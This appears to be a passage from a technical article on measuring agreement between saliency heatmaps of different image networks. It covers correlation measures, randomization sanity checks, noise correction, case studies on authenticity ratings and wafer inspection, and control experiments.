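For unrelated heatmaps, r is 0 and the cosine is 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.10 for concentrated heatmaps with c = 3 and 0.80 for diffuse ones with c = 0.5. Two heatmaps can therefore have a cosine of 0.80 just because both networks spread their saliency widely. For very concentrated heatmaps, the cosine and r are nearly the same.

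Cosine similarity is more useful for signed heatmaps, where it helps explain a negative r. It does not reduce the influence of outliers, because extreme scores dominate its sums of products and squares, as they do in r.

### Choosing measures in advance

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists more than ten ways to measure the similarity of two heatmaps. With so many options, a researcher can easily find one that supports a preferred conclusion. The pair that shares a hot region on 5% of the image, with unrelated noise elsewhere, has a top-5% overlap of 1.00, an r of 0.83 that falls to 0.31 after clipping at 3, and a ρ of 0.14. A researcher could report the overlap to argue that a compressed network works like the original, or ρ to argue that it doesn't.

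Significance tests have the same problem. If a researcher ran five independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would come out significant by chance 23% of the time. Similarity measures are related, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

Pernet and colleagues advise choosing a method based on the data, not on the results the method gives. For heatmaps, a researcher can look at scatter plots for a few dozen pilot images, choose the measures and their settings, and apply them to the remaining images. The settings to record include k, the clipping limit and the width of any blur.

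Using more than one measure is still worthwhile, because a single value can hide an important disagreement. Stefani and colleagues found that their three measures usually ranked images similarly, but Jensen–Shannon similarity alone would not have revealed the near-zero correlation for Vision Mamba on chest X-rays. Adding measures that share the same weaknesses helps much less. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend choosing measures by their assumptions. One main measure and one or two others with different weaknesses are usually enough.

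| Question | Measure | Remaining faults |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores rise and fall in proportion? | Pearson's r | Extreme cells can decide it; small shifts lower it |
| Do they do so when no few cells can dominate? | Pearson's r after clipping | Depends on the limit; can hide a real shared peak; small shifts lower it |
| Do the networks put the cells in the same order? | Spearman's ρ | Unimportant cells count fully; ties distort it; small shifts lower it |
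| Do the highest-scoring cells coincide? | Top-k overlap | Depends on k; ignores all other cells; small shifts lower it |
| Are the highest-scoring cells close together? | Locality-sensitive overlap | Depends on k and w; chance level can be very high |
| Do the heatmaps agree apart from small shifts? | Pearson's r after blurring | Depends on the width; loses detail; extreme cells can still decide it |
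| How far apart is the saliency? | Earth mover's distance | Rewards compromises; faint background can dominate; slow on large grids |
| Do the heatmaps have the same local patterns? | SSIM | Depends on scaling, constants and window; empty areas raise it |
| How much do the scores overlap, counting from zero? | Cosine similarity | Extreme cells can decide it; high for any two diffuse unsigned heatmaps |

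## What agreement between heatmaps shows about the networks

Inferring from the correlation between two heatmaps that the networks work alike, or differently, assumes that each heatmap reflects what its network relies on and little else. Networks with little in common can still produce highly correlated heatmaps because of image edges, a shared preference for the centre or the attribution method itself. Noise can also make the correlation low when the networks use the same evidence.

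Even when outliers don't inflate it, a high r shows only that the two networks use evidence from similar parts of the image, because a heatmap doesn't show what that evidence is. Two networks may both highlight a bird's head while one responds to the shape of the beak and the other to the colour of the feathers. Their heatmaps would not reveal this difference, but recolouring the head and running both networks again would.

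### Similarity that comes from the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks very similar to several popular kinds of heatmap. They explain why with a simple network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image and adds up the positive results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby results are positive. These results all have the same sign in a plain area but differ in sign along an edge, so edges appear in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random.

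In their main test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3 with random ones in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and compared the heatmap at each step with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. On a bone X-ray, its heatmaps from a trained network and from one with random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Two networks compared using Guided Backpropagation would therefore get a high r regardless of what they had learned.

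Another test shuffled the labels of the training images instead of altering the network directly. The network memorized the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Its plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value gave a mixed result, which depended on the sign. As an illustration, take a white digit that covers 20% of a black image, and two networks whose gradients are unrelated bell-shaped noise. Multiplying by the pixel values sets the black area to zero in both heatmaps:

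| Scores compared | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute values | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The networks share nothing, and the whole correlation in the second row comes from the digit's outline. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same difference in real networks. When they randomized the top layers, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero, but that of absolute values stayed high.

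Shuffling heatmaps among images addresses patterns that a network repeats in every image, but it does not detect heatmaps that merely trace edges. Edges differ from image to image, so two such heatmaps will agree far better when they come from the same image than when they come from different ones.

What agreement shows also depends on the layer the heatmaps come from. *CASE* (2025), which introduces a method for making heatmaps more specific to a class, also tested existing methods on DenseNet-201, a convolutional network. When the heatmaps came from the network's final normalization layer instead of its last convolutional layer, most methods no longer gave significantly different heatmaps for different classes. Two networks could agree closely on such heatmaps because both respond to the main object, even if they use different parts of it to name the class. Correlating each network's heatmap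 for the right class with its heatmap for a wrong class would show whether its heatmaps depend on the class.

### What a scrambled network keeps

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give two reasons not to rank attribution methods by how much their heatmaps change in the randomization test, with the most change ranked best.

Part of a faithful heatmap should survive when a network's weights are randomized from the output down, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap leaves the grass blank before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of channels has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size, then under random weights, when the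 strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's equals or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more of a network's output when a layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34 and found that the network's scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated with the original scores. The heatmap also changed very little, which was correct because the randomization had barely altered the network.

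Their other objection is that noise gets the best score. They prove this for the structural similarity index by showing that, among heatmaps that don't correlate negatively with the original, expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. In the supplement, they prove the same for Spearman correlation and for a normalized squared error. The supplement does not cover Pearson correlation, but the argument applies directly, because r has the covariance in its numerator and is zero when the covariance is zero.

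Binder and colleagues also covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how much the output fell. The regions found by Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, mattered more than those found by plain gradients, which pass it. Passing the test by a wide margin therefore does not prove that a method is good. The result also does not make Guided Backpropagation suitable for comparing networks, since a method can find important pixels on most images by finding edges. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the heatmap at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly treats such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

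Both objections apply when the second network is trained. Networks that share layers should have similar heatmaps, and a noisy method makes any two networks look different.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Suppose each heatmap is the sum of a stable pattern and noise, and the noise is unrelated to the patterns and to the noise in the other heatmap. The share of a heatmap's variance that comes from its stable pattern is its reliability. Only the patterns contribute to the covariance of the two heatmaps, but the noise still adds to both variances, so

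observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B).

Two heatmaps with the same pattern and separate noise have a correlation equal to their reliability, which gives a simple way to estimate it. In the study of image authenticity by Re Depaolini and Hasson, Grad-CAM heatmaps from retrained copies had an average r of 0.78 for DenseNet161 and 0.85 for EfficientNetB3. If one copy of each had exactly the same stable pattern, their observed correlation would still be only about

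√(0.78 × 0.85) = 0.81.

An observed r of 0.40 between the two networks' heatmaps would correspond to a true r of 0.49 after dividing by 0.81 to correct for unreliability. If both reliabilities were 0.50, the same observed r would correspond to a true r of 0.80, and the conclusion about the networks would be quite different.

Differences between retrained copies of a network are noise when the claim is about two architectures, but they are real differences to a team that wants to replace one particular network with another. For that team, the only noise is variation between runs of the same heatmap method on the same network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM give identical heatmaps each time, so their reliability for this purpose is 1, while LIME's is lower because its heatmaps vary between runs.

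The correction has two weaknesses. It treats any repeatable pattern as meaningful, so a heatmap with the same blob in the same corner every time would have perfect reliability. It also assumes that the noise in the two networks' heatmaps is independent. If LIME uses the same random masks for both networks, their errors may be correlated, and the corrected value can exceed 1.

### Six architectures trained on the same ratings

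Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know whether heatmaps could reveal which cues people use when they judge how authentic an image is. They took 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated and trained ten copies of each of six architectures to predict the average rating. Predictions from the different architectures had average correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 with the ratings. The researchers then compared heatmaps for 138 images:

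| Architecture | Grad-CAM, r between copies | LIME, r between copies | Grad-CAM, top-5% overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Agreement across architectures was much lower. It was weak to moderate with Grad-CAM and mostly low with LIME. With pixel masking it was near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks, which have very similar designs.

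Noise between copies can't explain the Grad-CAM result. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten heatmaps before comparing architectures, which removes most of the noise. The reliability of an average of ten heatmaps is 10R/(1 + 9R), where R is the reliability of one. This is 0.97 for DenseNet161 and 0.98 for EfficientNetB3, so averaging raises the cap on r from 0.81 to 0.98.

The masking result is less clear because masking took so long that the researchers used only one copy of each architecture, so they could not measure how well copies agree. If the reliabilities were around 0.1, correlations near zero would be unavoidable. The correlation of 0.35 for the VGG pair shows that masking heatmaps can agree to some extent, but it sets no lower limit on the reliability of the other four architectures.

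The copies of an architecture shared frozen layers, which also partly explains why agreement was 0.99 within an architecture but weak across architectures. Given Binder and colleagues' argument about intact layers, high agreement between copies was to be expected. The paper is also inconsistent about which coefficient it used across architectures, since its captions label those correlations Spearman but its text gives the 0.35 as Pearson's r. If it used different coefficients within and across architectures, that could account for part of the gap.

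Another concern is that Grad-CAM used the last convolution in DenseNet161's final block. In the standard architecture, that convolution produces only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that the trained part of the network receives. The researchers then pruned about 41% of the feature maps, separately for each copy. The heatmap therefore leaves out most of the information behind the prediction, which might explain the lower agreement between copies and some of the disagreement with other architectures.

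The evidence of a real difference is stronger for the VGG networks because it includes a result that doesn't depend on heatmaps. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. After the researchers removed the part that quality could explain, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the correlations for the other four networks were 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps also differed from the others'. Together, these two independent results make it likely that the VGG networks use different cues from the other four, but there is no such evidence that the other four differ from one another.

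Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network's heatmaps are only weak evidence of how people make judgments, even when the network predicts those judgments well. The data support that caution, but they don't show whether the architectures relied on different parts of the images or the heatmaps misrepresented what the architectures relied on. A randomization test might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

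### Two wafer inspectors with equal accuracy

The evidence in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* points more clearly to the heatmaps as the source of disagreement. A ResNet18 with added attention layers and a DenseNet121 were equally accurate, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps rarely peaked in the same quarter of the wafer. This comparison was made by eye, and the paper does not report a correlation between the two networks' heatmaps.

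Grad-CAM may have been able to distinguish only the quarters of a wafer map. In their standard form, both architectures shrink an image 32-fold in each direction before the last convolutional layer, which would reduce a map of 64 by 64 pixels to a grid of 2 by 2 cells. Each network's heatmap also hardly changed from wafer to wafer, so hundreds of disagreements provide little more evidence than one.

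The audit also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered. It set pixels to zero in order of their scores, highest first, and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the whole process. A low average means that the heatmap found the important pixels early. For comparison, the audit removed pixels in random order and in the order given by RISE, a masking method that covers random parts of the image 4,000 times:

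| Order of removal | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance, so the disagreement between its heatmaps for the two networks is almost useless as evidence about the networks. RISE worked well on both, but they could still rely on different small sets of pixels. Correlating their RISE heatmaps would have been the natural next step, but the audit does not report that correlation.

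Grad-CAM did better on photographs of manufactured objects. There, the same test gave it 0.41 with the ResNet18 and 0.67 with the DenseNet121, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for RISE. Checking an attribution method on one dataset therefore doesn't establish that it is reliable on another.

### Different evidence or poor heatmaps

If noise can't explain a low correlation, the networks may rely on different things, the heatmaps may be poor evidence of what the networks rely on, or both.

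*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) argues for the first reading, concluding that the two architectures it compares use substantially different visual evidence. It introduces a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that keeps a network's output nearly unchanged when distorted copies of the image fill the rest. The paper applies this method to ViT-S/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Heatmaps from repeated searches on the same network had an r of 0.83 to 0.87, while heatmaps from the two networks had an r of only 0.27 to 0.33. For heatmaps that preserve the class probability, correcting for noise raises r only from 0.27 to 0.32. Both networks' heatmaps also did similarly well in tests that removed or restored the highlighted pixels.

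That argument is stronger than most, but it can fail because an image often contains more evidence than a network needs. If a dog's head and body are each enough, both networks may use both, but a small difference in the objective could lead the search to select the head for one network and the body for the other. Repeated searches on the same network would still agree.

Four controls help to separate the readings.

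The correlation between heatmaps from retrained copies of one network sets a ceiling on the correlation to expect between different networks. If the copies correlate at 0.50, an r of 0.45 between two architectures is not evidence that the architectures differ. If the claim is about how the networks learn, the copies need to be fully retrained from new random weights.

Correlating network A's heatmaps with those from a copy of B with scrambled weights, and B's with those from a scrambled copy of A, gives a baseline for r. All layers should be scrambled, because intact ones rightly preserve part of the heatmap. Random noise is a poor substitute because it reflects neither the edges in the image nor the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues found that its average similarity to real heatmaps was within 0.005 of zero. An r barely above the scrambled-network baseline is weak evidence of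 shared learning, even if it looks fairly high on its own.

If Grad-CAM and a masking method both show the same difference between the networks, that difference is less likely to come from a flaw in one method. The two methods should work in different ways, because similar methods share flaws. Correlating the two methods' heatmaps for the same network is also useful. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined all 60 of their networks into one predictor and found an r of only 0.5 to 0.6 between its LIME and pixel-masking heatmaps, although both methods cover parts of the image. If heatmaps of one network differ more between methods than heatmaps from one method differ between networks, they can't support a fine distinction between the networks.

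Masking methods have an advantage here because there is a limit to how much their scores can differ between two networks whose outputs are similar. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives this bound and finds that the methods reliably pass the randomization test. It also computes each original heatmap twice to show how much of any change is sampling noise. However, the bound applies to the size of the difference rather than to r, so tiny differences in the scores can still produce a low correlation if a heatmap is nearly flat.

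**Masking the disputed region in both networks.** This is the most direct control, because it tests the networks instead of comparing more heatmaps. Suppose only A's heatmap highlights a certain region. The researcher covers it, runs both networks, and records how far each score for the class falls:

| Network A's score | Network B's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hardly changes | The networks differ, as the heatmaps suggested |
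| Falls | Falls | B relies on the region too, and its heatmap missed it |
| Hardly changes | Falls | Both heatmaps are misleading |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The region doesn't matter, or other evidence can replace it |

The comparison also needs the same test on a region that only B's heatmap highlights. For the last row, covering both disputed regions at once shows whether a network could use one in place of the other. Covering random regions of the same size shows how much the scores fall when any part of the image is covered.

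The result can depend on what replaces the region. In the wafer audit, a vision transformer's heatmaps ranked best of four networks' when the pixels were replaced with zeros, with an average probability of 0.22, but second worst when they were blurred, with 0.69. A blurred patch may leave enough of a defect for the network to recognize, while a black one may look unlike anything in its training data. The finding is much more reliable if two kinds of filling give the same pattern of results over many images. A researcher who can run only one of the four controls should choose this one when r is low and the scrambled network when r is high.
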